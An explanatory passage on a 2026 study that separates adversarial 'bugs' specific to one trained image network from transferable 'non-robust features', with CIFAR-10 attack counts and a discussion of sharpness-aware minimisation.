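Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can alter. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these examples from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one trained network.

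To tell bugs from features, they trained four more copies of each network with different random seeds. They measured the difference between the copies' average outputs for the original and altered pictures, then divided it by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies' output changes about as much as it would for a picture of the other class, so the attack has changed a feature. A value near 0 means that their output barely changes, so the example is a bug.

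The next table counts values below 0.1 as bugs, which is the loosest of the three reported cut-offs. V is given per 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and is calculated from the published accuracies under a 100-step PGD attack.

| L∞ budget | V, standard training | Share of bugs | V, adversarial training | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2,760 | 64.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 5/255 | 9,340 | 14.5% | 900 | 42.8% |
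| 8/255 | 9,340 | 0.2% | 2,620 | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 8,640 | 3.5% |

At 8/255 the attack found roughly 960 bugs in the adversarially trained network and only about 20 in the standard one. This does not mean that adversarial training creates bugs, because the attack returns only one example per image, and Crawford and colleagues find that it favours features once the budget is large enough to change them. An image may have both weaknesses in the standard network, but the table counts only one.

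V counts both kinds equally, which is right for an attacker who has the network itself. An attacker who has only a separately trained copy would gain much less from bugs, because they rarely transfer from one network to another. A count that excluded bugs would be more informative for that threat model, though it would depend on how many copies the researcher trained and which cut-off they chose.

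Removing bugs may also reduce V only slightly. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. At 3/255 it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because for most images the attacker could use a feature instead.
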